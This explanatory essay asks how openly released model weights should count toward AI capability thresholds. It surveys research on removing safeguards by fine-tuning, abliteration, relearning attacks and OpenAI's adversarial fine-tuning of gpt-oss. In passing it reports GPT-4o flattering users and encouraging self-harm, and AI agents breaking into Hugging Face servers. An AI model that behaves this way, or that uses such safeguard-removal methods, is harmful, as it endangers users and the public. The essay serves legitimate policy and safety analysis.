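# Should openly released model weights count toward AI capability limits and thresholds?

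## What does it mean to count an open-weight model toward a limit?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, known as weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so other people can use the model only through a service such as a chatbot. Governments and AI companies have begun to set limits on advanced models, and treaty proposals would add more. Such limits are easiest to apply to a model that stays in one form and in one organisation's keeping, but anyone can copy and change an open-weight model as soon as it is released. Anyone who writes a limit therefore needs a counting rule, which sets out what to measure against the limit and who is responsible for the result.

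### Weights and training

Weights are the numbers that set the strength of connections between nodes in a neural network, the kind of program behind today's general-purpose AI. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the outputs improve. Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model to date when the Chinese company Moonshot published it in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion such parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at any one step, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

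Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which the model learns patterns from a very large dataset. Post-training is all the training that follows. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset to change what the model does, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers also use post-training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Those refusals are stored in the same weights as the rest of the model's behaviour, and a person who has downloaded the weights can also post-train the model, with other aims.

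Calling open-weight models "open source" usually overstates what the developer has shared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most developers of public models withhold the training data and code, and that some attach restrictive licences. For a limit on dangerous capabilities, the missing parts matter less than one might expect, because the weights alone are enough to run and retrain the model. Licences give developers only weak control over how a model is used. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly prohibited.

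### What a developer gives up on release

A company that runs a closed model can place filters around it, watch for misuse, ban customers, fix faults and, as a last resort, shut it down. Publishing the weights removes or weakens all of these controls. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially disable filters that sit outside the model. The developer also has no general way to see what people do with their copies.

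The same authors contrast two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users download more than three million times a month. A developer can publish a corrected version of such a model, but nobody has to install it. Hosting platforms can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a real barrier to casual malicious users, though not to a determined person who finds a copy elsewhere.

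Even Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open weights that Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and many other companies signed, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe release as one-directional because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. This matters for counting when a regulator underestimates a model's capabilities. The developer of a closed model can still restrict it when the error is discovered, but the developer of an open-weight model can act with full effect only on measurements made before release.

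### The benefits that a rule has to weigh

Most of what people value in open weights also comes from this loss of control. Hospitals and firms can run a model on their own machines and keep sensitive data there. Communities can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and researchers can study its inner workings, which some safety research requires. Tse and colleagues add that open weights make it easier for new firms to enter the market and spread influence over AI beyond a few companies and countries.

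Defenders against cyberattacks sometimes need open-weight models too. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for its investigation after the safeguards on closed models misclassified the necessary reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it.

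The size of these benefits is harder to establish. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models, so they argue by analogy with open-source software, which is projected in one econometric study to contribute about 2.2% of national GDP in the long run. Signatories of the industry letter hold that open models broaden defensive capability. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, which sells closed models, replied in July 2026 that the opposite seemed at least as likely. His main worry was biology, where an attacker with a capable model might move quickly while vaccines and other defences take years. He nevertheless called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The disagreement thus concerns the most capable models, and a rule that covered every small model would give up benefits that hardly anyone disputes.

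### Three kinds of limit

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a rule requires safeguards or a review, or prohibits release. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and such frameworks typically attach specified precautions to these thresholds. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies also added safeguards to new models that year because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A capability threshold addresses the danger most directly, but it depends on tests, and test results depend on the form in which the testers receive the model.

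A compute threshold replaces ability with the amount of computation that went into training. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For most language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. The forward pass through the network takes about two, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight, takes about four. The developer of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²), or 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the figure *ÜberWeb* (2026) gives.

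The formula is rough but good enough for this purpose. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) reports that it differs by about 6% from a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and the European Commission (2025) accepts estimates within a margin of 30%. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those active parameters. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The correct figure is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas counting all 400 billion parameters would give about 4.1 × 10²⁵.

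That error would put Trinity Large over the best-known legal threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the provider of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The provider may keep training past this threshold, whereas a compute cap would forbid it.

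Regulators like training computation as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins and outsiders can check it. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to find the most advanced models, but they warn that its link with ability has weakened as more of the gains come from other sources, such as computation that a model uses while it answers. Open weights weaken that link further. Suppose that a modifier, meaning a person or organisation that changes a model someone else trained, fine-tunes Qwen3-8B on 100 million tokens. By the same formula, the extra training uses about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or some three millionths of the original total, so the compute count would barely change even if the model's abilities changed a lot.

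The remaining kind of limit, on holdings, restricts what a company or state may possess, as an arms treaty might restrict the number of missiles in a country's arsenal. It assumes that one party can have something while another lacks it, which isn't true of published weights. If a public model counts against everyone who can download it, one release could put every state over its limit on the same day. But a company could get under the limit by publishing the model that had put it over if public models count against nobody.

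### Four treatments, and one model that divides them

The simplest treatment is to exempt open-weight models. Supporters can point to the benefits above and to the paperwork burden on small developers and universities. But the exemption would also cover dangerous open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues note that policymakers face proposals for both exemptions and stricter requirements.

A rule can instead count as-released capability, meaning what the model can do in the form its developer publishes. This measure is precise because every tester can download the same file and repeat the test. But a model that refuses to help with a weapon may still contain the knowledge to do so, and testers of the published version can mistake the refusal for a lack of capability.

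Worst-case capability is what a skilled, well-resourced party could make the published model do by modifying it. It is a closer measure of the real danger, and Bengio and colleagues say developers of open-weight models should test for it as well as running the usual assessments. But the result is less certain, because it depends on how much money, data and time the testers assume an attacker has, and because one failed attempt to make a model dangerous doesn't show that another would fail.

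Under the baseline treatment, regulators judge later models against those that are already public. They count only the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools make possible.

To see how much these treatments differ, suppose a regulator scores dangerous ability from 0 to 100 and requires a review before release for any model above 70. A developer wants to publish a model that scores 60, but it scores 75 after a skilled team fine-tunes it. The best model already public scores 72 after similar fine-tuning.

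| Treatment | What the regulator compares | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Nothing | Outside the rule, whatever the score |
| As-released capability | 60 with the threshold of 70 | Under by 10 points; release goes ahead |
| Worst-case capability | 75 with the threshold of 70 | Over by 5 points; review before release |
| Baseline | 75 with the public model's 72 | Adds 3 points; the outcome turns on how large an increase the rule allows |

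On these figures, the model could be released under either an exemption or an as-released count, but a model that scored 71 as released would pass only under the exemption. The result under the baseline rule is the least certain because it depends on how large an increase the rule allows. The model passes if the limit is five points, even though its worst-case score is above the threshold, but fails if the limit is two. The baseline rule also has to compare both models after fine-tuning. If 72 were the older model's score before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning raised it to 80, the new model would add nothing to what the public already has. The older model is itself above the threshold of 70, but no rule can recall it now that its weights are public.

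These treatments can be combined with other positions on openness. Amodei, for example, wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and would use the tests to determine whether open weights add to the risk. His position rules out an exemption for open models but does not settle whether the testers should record the 60 or the 75.

### Who answers for the score

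The developer in the example published a model that scored 60, and someone else modified it to score 75. A rule might hold the developer responsible, because only the developer could have prevented every later version, by not releasing the weights. Or it might hold the modifier responsible for taking the model over the limit. But modifiers are numerous and often hard to find. CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", a word for models that no longer refuse requests. The host that distributes the modified copy is easier to find, but it controls only its own website. A treaty might hold a state responsible, either the one where the developer works or the one where someone runs the model.

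Existing practice does not settle the question. Casper and colleagues observe that an open-weight model often passes through many stages of modification and redistribution, in several jurisdictions, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm. The answer depends partly on what the rule measures. If it counts as-released capability, the developer stays under the threshold at 60 and the modifier is the first to cross it. If it counts worst-case capability, the developer is over the threshold at 75 before anyone has modified the model. Which of these is fairer depends a lot on how hard it is to add the extra 15 points. If only a national laboratory could add them, after months of work, it would be odd to attribute them to the developer. If one person could add them in an afternoon, the published score of 60 would be for a version that hardly anyone with bad intentions would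 use.

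## How easily can a released model's restrictions be undone?

How hard it is to add those 15 points depends largely on how the developer kept the published score down to 60. Most developers rely on trained refusals, which leave the ability in place. Some also try to make sure the model lacks dangerous knowledge, either by leaving such material out of the training data or by "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase something the model has already learned. A modifier can get past a refusal by changing only how the model responds, but if the knowledge is really missing, the modifier has to find the material and teach it to the model.

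Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard built into the weights survives modification. Casper and colleagues argue that it can never be complete, because enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. Developers can at best make this difficult. A counting rule therefore needs to account for how much money, skill and data the work takes, and for the adaptation time, which is how long a given party needs to adapt a released model to a restricted use.

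### Trained refusals

Removing a model's refusals has been cheap for years. As Gomes (2026) recounts in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples could undo a model's safety training for less than $0.20. The method worked on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let its customers fine-tune.

That result showed how fragile refusals were, but not how much ability lay behind them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured both. They took Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two open-weight families, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and removed the refusals either by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests or by editing the weights directly, without training. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests,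 and the modified ones complied with up to 95%. Scores on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge hardly changed. The refusals had hidden a latent capability, which is an ability that a model has but does not show in ordinary use or testing.

Dombrowski and colleagues combined the two measurements into one rough figure:

effective dangerous capability ≈ accuracy on the knowledge test × rate of compliance

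The largest Llama model answered about 85% of the biology questions correctly. For a model with that accuracy, accuracy multiplied by compliance is 0.04 at 5% compliance and 0.81 at 95%. The smallest Llama model scored about 55%, so its product would rise only from 0.03 to 0.52. The gap between guarded and unguarded versions grows with size because larger models answer more questions correctly, while refusals keep the guarded figure near zero at almost every size. A regulator who counted only as-released capability would therefore see little difference between small and large models.

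The figure is only a proxy, because the test questions are harmless and a model may do worse on dangerous ones. Guessing alone would also get a quarter of the four-option questions right. Fine-tuning lowered scores on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points in most cases, while the direct edit did not noticeably lower them.

By 2026, removing a model's restrictions no longer required a research team. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes a test of modified models that the Financial Times ran with the AI safety group Alice that May. The Financial Times used a free tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The tool's creator said he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that the technique is a known challenge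 for all open models and that it evaluates its models rigorously before launch. The test showed that the modified models would answer, but it did not establish that their answers would have helped anyone build a weapon.

### What survives a determined attempt

Crude retraining can make a model compliant but useless. When *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) modified Qwen3-8B to maximise compliance alone, the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. The study therefore excluded modifications that lowered a model's score by more than a tenth. It tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, searching through 40 settings for each pairing of model and method. Replies to harmful requests were graded from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness.

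Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. The worst-case scores for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defence ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models did not appear more resistant in early tests. With 64 harmful examples, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93. Even fine-tuning on harmless data raised the scores somewhat, so a company that adapts a model for its own business can accidentally weaken its refusals.

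Five of the 21 models had undergone extra training designed to resist tampering. One method, TAR, simulates attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them. It lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the TAR model's general score before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the same model without it. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven such defences to three models, and none of the defences withstood full-strength attacks. Some did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Careful tuning of a defence called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 under those conditions, but someone who has downloaded the weights has no reason to stop at 64 steps.

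A regulator should also be careful with developers' own claims about tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. Testers outside the original teams found that the best methods resisted several hundred steps.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge itself from a model. A widely used method, RMU, trains the model so that its internal representations of a dangerous topic become random noise while those of other topics stay the same. If this erased the knowledge, anyone trying to restore it would have to teach the model the whole topic again.

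Deeb and Roger tested that in 2024 by splitting the facts a model was supposed to have forgotten into two groups, retraining the model on one group, and then questioning it about the other. Retraining could not have taught the model those other facts, so correct answers meant that the facts had stayed in the weights. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), the test recovered more than 88% of the supposedly lost knowledge from leading methods. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an even easier method, in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous ability in a model treated with RMU.

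On this evidence, unlearning is little better than training a model to refuse. Tamper-resistant training tries to make the safeguard harder to remove, and unlearning tries to remove the underlying knowledge, but both start from a model that has already learned the material. They mostly leave a recoverable capability, meaning one that a developer has suppressed but someone else can restore at low cost.

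### Leaving the material out

A developer can avoid that problem by filtering the data before pretraining, the first long stage of training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology. Their strictest filter discarded about 8% of the pretraining documents. Their two-stage filtering pipeline used less than 1% as much computation as training. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats and no worse on unrelated subjects.

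The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on relevant biology text. The filtering withstood 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on unrelated encyclopaedia text. A safeguard added after training quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge, because the new text contained nothing about the subject and the models had no hidden knowledge of it to recover.

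In later experiments, filtering was again harder to reverse than unlearning, but the margin varied. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing individual medical words and phrases from the training data left their largest model as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Undoing this took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, an unlearning method. Undoing the removal of whole documents, the kind of filtering O'Brien and colleagues had used, took only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues measured recovery with test questions, while Rathi and Radford measured how well the model predicted text, so neither multiple is a general property of filtering.

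*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out medical documents and also regularly interrupted training to push the model away from predicting some of the documents it had removed. At about 1 billion parameters, a modifier needed 20 times as many tokens to reverse this combination as to reverse filtering alone. Adding RMU to a filtered model raised the number of tokens needed by only about half.

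Such multiples are less reassuring when the cost being multiplied is small. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. They left viral proteins out of the training data, fine-tuned the finished models on the missing sequences, and calculated what the computation cost. They also estimated the cost of a single run from *Deep Ignorance*.

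| Experiment | Largest model | Original training | Retraining | Retraining as a share of the original | Approximate cost of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | 550 billion tokens | 305 million tokens | 0.06% | $50 |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion parameters | 315 billion tokens | up to 1.4 billion tokens | 0.4% | $47–79 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion parameters | 21 billion tokens | 2.1 million tokens | 0.01% | a few cents |

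The cost of retraining Glarou and Jaggi's model is based on six operations per parameter per token, at the chip speed and rental price that Maiwald and colleagues assume. The retraining would take less than a minute on one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. By then the model had caught up only in predicting medical text, and it still did worse on medical questions than a model with filtering alone after the same retraining. Even so, all of these costs are tiny. Casper and colleagues likewise point out that even a model that resists thousands of training steps may cost an attacker only tens of dollars to retrain.

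If computation is this cheap, the strength of filtering depends on how hard the missing material is to get. O'Brien and colleagues think that good data could be the main obstacle. The biology dataset they used belongs to a collection of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. Maiwald and colleagues could get their data easily because most relevant protein sequences are in public databases. Their estimate for *Deep Ignorance* also assumes that a suitable dataset is already available. Filtering therefore protects best when the missing knowledge is scarce. If a developer filters out text from the public web, others can still find it there, though they would have to search for it and clean it.

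### When the information arrives later

Someone who wants to get around a model's filtering may not need to retrain it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave their models each question with a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did poorly without the abstracts but well with them. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read and use them, and many current systems can search the web for facts they lack. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, blocked these answers. But no combination of defences withstood the researchers both fine-tuning the model and supplying the abstracts.

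How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the document. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves. That is a fair point about questions with one-line answers, but it is less reassuring when the difficulty is in combining many papers or working out why an experiment failed. Their questions did not test such tasks.

Filtering seems to work for large bodies of precise fact, such as a branch of biology, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one version of filtering had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and they regard cybersecurity as an open problem because the skills of attack and defence overlap. A developer could hardly remove the ability to find software flaws without also removing the ability to fix them. For a capability threshold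 on hacking, a model's worst-case capability is therefore likely to stay close to what it could do before its developer taught it to refuse.

### Size, and the first person to share a copy

The most capable open-weight models are also the largest, and they take more computation to modify because each training token passes through more parameters. In the protein experiment, restoring the ability to predict viral sequences took at most 0.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at 150 million parameters and between 14 and 24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at 3 billion. It is uncertain whether the largest language models will follow the same curve. Maiwald and colleagues found that bigger models needed retraining equal to a larger share of their original training, while Rathi and Radford found a smaller share.

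Memory is a harder limit for an amateur. The toolkit of Dombrowski and colleagues can modify models of up to about 300 billion parameters on one machine with eight H100 chips. Those chips hold 640 gigabytes in total, and a 300-billion-parameter model takes up 600 at two bytes per parameter. The largest Llama model needs 810, so the researchers had to write separate code and work on a compressed version. At two bytes per parameter, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 need 5.6 terabytes, or nine such machines just to hold the weights. That is about $290 an hour at the price Maiwald and colleagues use, $4 an hour per chip, not counting the extra memory that training needs. Compression would reduce the bill. The expense might deter a hobbyist, but a small company or a criminal group with some engineering skill could still go ahead.

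Only one of them has to succeed, however. Once a modifier publishes the altered weights, everyone else can download them, and their adaptation time falls to the time the download takes. They still need hardware to run the model, or a service that will run it for them, but not the skill, data or computation needed to modify it. The creator of the tool in the Financial Times test said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 modified models, and that users had downloaded those 13 million times, according to The Irish Times. Some of those will be repeat downloads, but the figures still suggest that most users of such models never modify one themselves. Altered image generators are in wide use too. Casper and colleagues report that open-weight ones have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

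If a skilled person is willing to remove a model's restrictions and share the result, a tester estimating worst-case capability should assume that person's abilities rather than a typical criminal's. Many people are clearly willing to do this for refusals, often simply because they dislike being refused. Fewer would assemble a dangerous biology dataset, train a filtered model on it and publish the result. A state weapons programme that did the work would have good reason to keep it secret. Perhaps the best argument for filtering dangerous material out of training data is that it reduces the number of people who might be the first to share a modified model, even though it doesn't stop a capable modifier.

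### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

Gomes objects to treating any of this as a problem of open weights. Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, and many companies sell fine-tuning for models whose weights they don't release. In Gomes's view, a rule that restricts only the distribution of weights does not fix the underlying weakness.

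Both share this weakness, but a company that runs a fine-tuning service has defences that a publisher of weights lacks. Hossain and colleagues point out that the company can screen the training data, alter the fine-tuning process as it runs, or repair the model afterwards. It can also limit how much training a customer buys, and some of the defences in their benchmark began to work under roughly that condition. These measures are far from perfect, and researchers have got past the screening with harmful training data that looks innocent. But the altered model stays on the company's servers, so a customer can't post it for others to download.

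Gomes's objection is therefore a good reason to test a closed model together with any fine-tuning its customers can buy. It doesn't justify counting an open-weight model only in the form in which it was released, because anyone can modify that model without being screened, train it without limit, and share the result.

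## How can a developer measure what others could turn a model into?

A regulator who counts worst-case capability needs a score for versions of a model that nobody has made yet. Before release only the developer has the weights, so the developer has to make some of those versions itself, by retraining the model for harmful purposes as an attacker might and testing the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this malicious fine-tuning as necessary for judging the worst an open-weight model could do, but adds that few developers do it and that it is still unclear how to make the estimate rigorous.

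### Why every test gives a lower bound

Worst-case capability depends on how much the modifier can spend, so it helps to define it for a given budget:

worst-case capability at budget B = the highest score among all the versions that someone with budget B could make

The published model is one of those versions, because leaving it unchanged requires no spending, so the highest score is at least as high as the published model's score and may be much higher. A bigger budget cannot lower the highest score, because it still covers every modification that a smaller budget does. In the earlier example, a skilled team raised a model's score from 60 to 75. Both scores were lower bounds on the worst case, because another team might have reached 80 with a better method.

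Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do. More elicitation brings the measured score closer to the model's true maximum, but testers can't tell how far below it the score still is.

Many developers have measured only the lowest of these bounds. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm from how often the published model refused unsafe requests. Outside testers, too, often test only the published model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the safeguards of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Its tests covered only prompts written to trick the model into answering, not changes to the weights.

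### OpenAI's attack on its own model

The study by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI contributed to the company's decision to publish gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported an attack of this kind before release.

The study assumes an attacker who has technical skill, good systems for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computation, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At $4 per chip-hour, the price Maiwald and colleagues assumed for their retraining costs, $1 million would buy 250,000 hours, or about 12% of the original total.

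The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. Its score on a test of graduate-level science stayed about the same. They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking.

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web and gave it public and in-house sets of questions. In early trials, the model trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers used o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, to insert errors into existing procedures for gpt-oss to find. They note that a novice would probably lack the expertise to build some of these datasets.

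For hacking, the researchers used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. The model could use a terminal, standard security tools and the web, though they blocked sites that contained solutions.

The researchers wanted to know whether either version would reach "High", a capability threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model is High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. No laboratory test can safely measure that directly, so they relied mostly on harmless questions about skills an attacker would need. They compared the results with those of human experts, o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

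| Biology test | Expert score | Tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' consensus answers | Between the two | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
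| Finding errors in published procedures | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the higher baseline | Below both | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below | Below | Clearly above |

The published gpt-oss scored zero on the written questions because it refused them all, so measuring it only as released would have put it at the bottom of a test on which the tuned version beat the experts. The tuned version's one-point lead over o3 means little, because some of the tests have margins of error several points wide. In the model card, which used the release version of gpt-oss rather than the study's slightly earlier one, o3 ranks first on the same questions.

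SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology, ran four more tests. On average, the tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

The hacking version improved much less. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. The researchers also tested models on five simulated computer networks, where they had to link several steps into a complete attack. Every model scored 0% without hints. Removing refusals could not have helped, because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests. Web access did not help much because the model ignored it in 74% of cases and got useful information from it in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

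An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect of repeated attempts with this formula:

share of challenges solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α describes how independent the attempts are. An α of 1 means they are fully independent, and a lower α means that the model tends to repeat its mistakes. With p at 20%, for example, solving 75% of the challenges would take seven attempts at each challenge if α were 1 and 39 if α were 0.5. The researchers fitted the formula to the model's actual results and estimated that it would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. That might be practical for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but an intruder who fails hundreds of times on a live network is likely to attract attention.

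OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version had reached High. The comparison between gpt-oss and other open-weight models is less certain. The researchers had not retrained the other models, and in most tests had not given them web access, so they underestimated what those models could do in the worst case. If anything, this exaggerates what gpt-oss added to the abilities already available to the public, but it doesn't affect how close the tuned model came to High.

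The study also did not test whether an attacker could make gpt-oss better at biology by training it on more biology text. OpenAI had filtered dangerous biology out of the model's training data and roughly halved the amount of several other biology datasets. Yet once both models had lost their refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without that halving. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little from adding biology text, but they list restoring the filtered documents among the things that could have raised gpt-oss's scores further.

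### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR saw an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on a version of o4-mini that OpenAI had retrained in the same way. The draft's results also came from o4-mini, so METR was mainly reviewing a plan for the gpt-oss experiments, which OpenAI then ran in light of the comments. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

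METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as urgent. Several concerned the test on published procedures, which METR considered especially important because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had missed the expert baseline. OpenAI fixed faults in an earlier version of the test that had made models look better than they were, retested all the models, and added the training data with deliberate errors. It also specified the attacker's resources and reported results for a version of gpt-oss without refusals, which helped to distinguish refusals from inability. METR had asked for charts showing whether more computation at answer time would raise the biology and hacking scores. It counted this recommendation as done, although OpenAI supplied the charts for only one evaluation.

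By METR's count, OpenAI carried out eight of the 17 recommendations and partly addressed a ninth, on clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it decides this through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had preregistered internal thresholds for biology, but it did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

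The study leaves a large gap for anyone who wants to use it as a model for regulation, because outsiders don't know which score OpenAI treats as the limit. The tuned gpt-oss beat a strong expert on the multiple-choice questions but fell short of the experts' consensus, so the result could count as a pass or a fail depending on that limit. Outsiders can check that the model scored below 54% on the published procedures, but they can't tell whether 55% would have stopped the release.

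The review was also less independent than a regulator's would be. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions. OpenAI did ask it to remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published study from the passage about the criteria for High. OpenAI's reason was that the draft was confidential.

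### How rarely developers do this

Despite these faults, OpenAI's study went much further than most developers' evaluations. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the research organisation RAND, examined how developers had evaluated open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. They argue that existing evaluation practices, mostly designed for closed models, miss risks particular to open weights. To fill the gap, they propose "proportional evaluation" approaches, with criteria numbered PE1, PE2 and so on. Only one of the 37 model families they reviewed met PE1 to PE4, and most met none of the criteria.

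The result agrees with what Casper and colleagues found, though the two are not fully independent because Casper worked on both. It doesn't show that the other 36 families are dangerous, since some may be too weak for any amount of fine-tuning to make them so. But a developer that has never tried to make its model dangerous has little basis for claiming that its model is one of these.

A rule that counted worst-case capability would therefore require a measurement that hardly any developer now makes. A regulator could make the measurement after release instead, but by then it could only record which models had exceeded the threshold.

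### What a pre-release test misses

Even a careful test measures only what attackers could do with the methods available at the time. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss fairly simple tools, and they acknowledge that it might have done better with specialised hacking software, with a program that divides a long task among several copies of the model, or in combination with other models. Independent testers face the same difficulty. The UK's AI Security Institute tested open-weight models for hacking ability in 2026 and warned that it might have slightly underestimated them because nobody had tuned them for the tests, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

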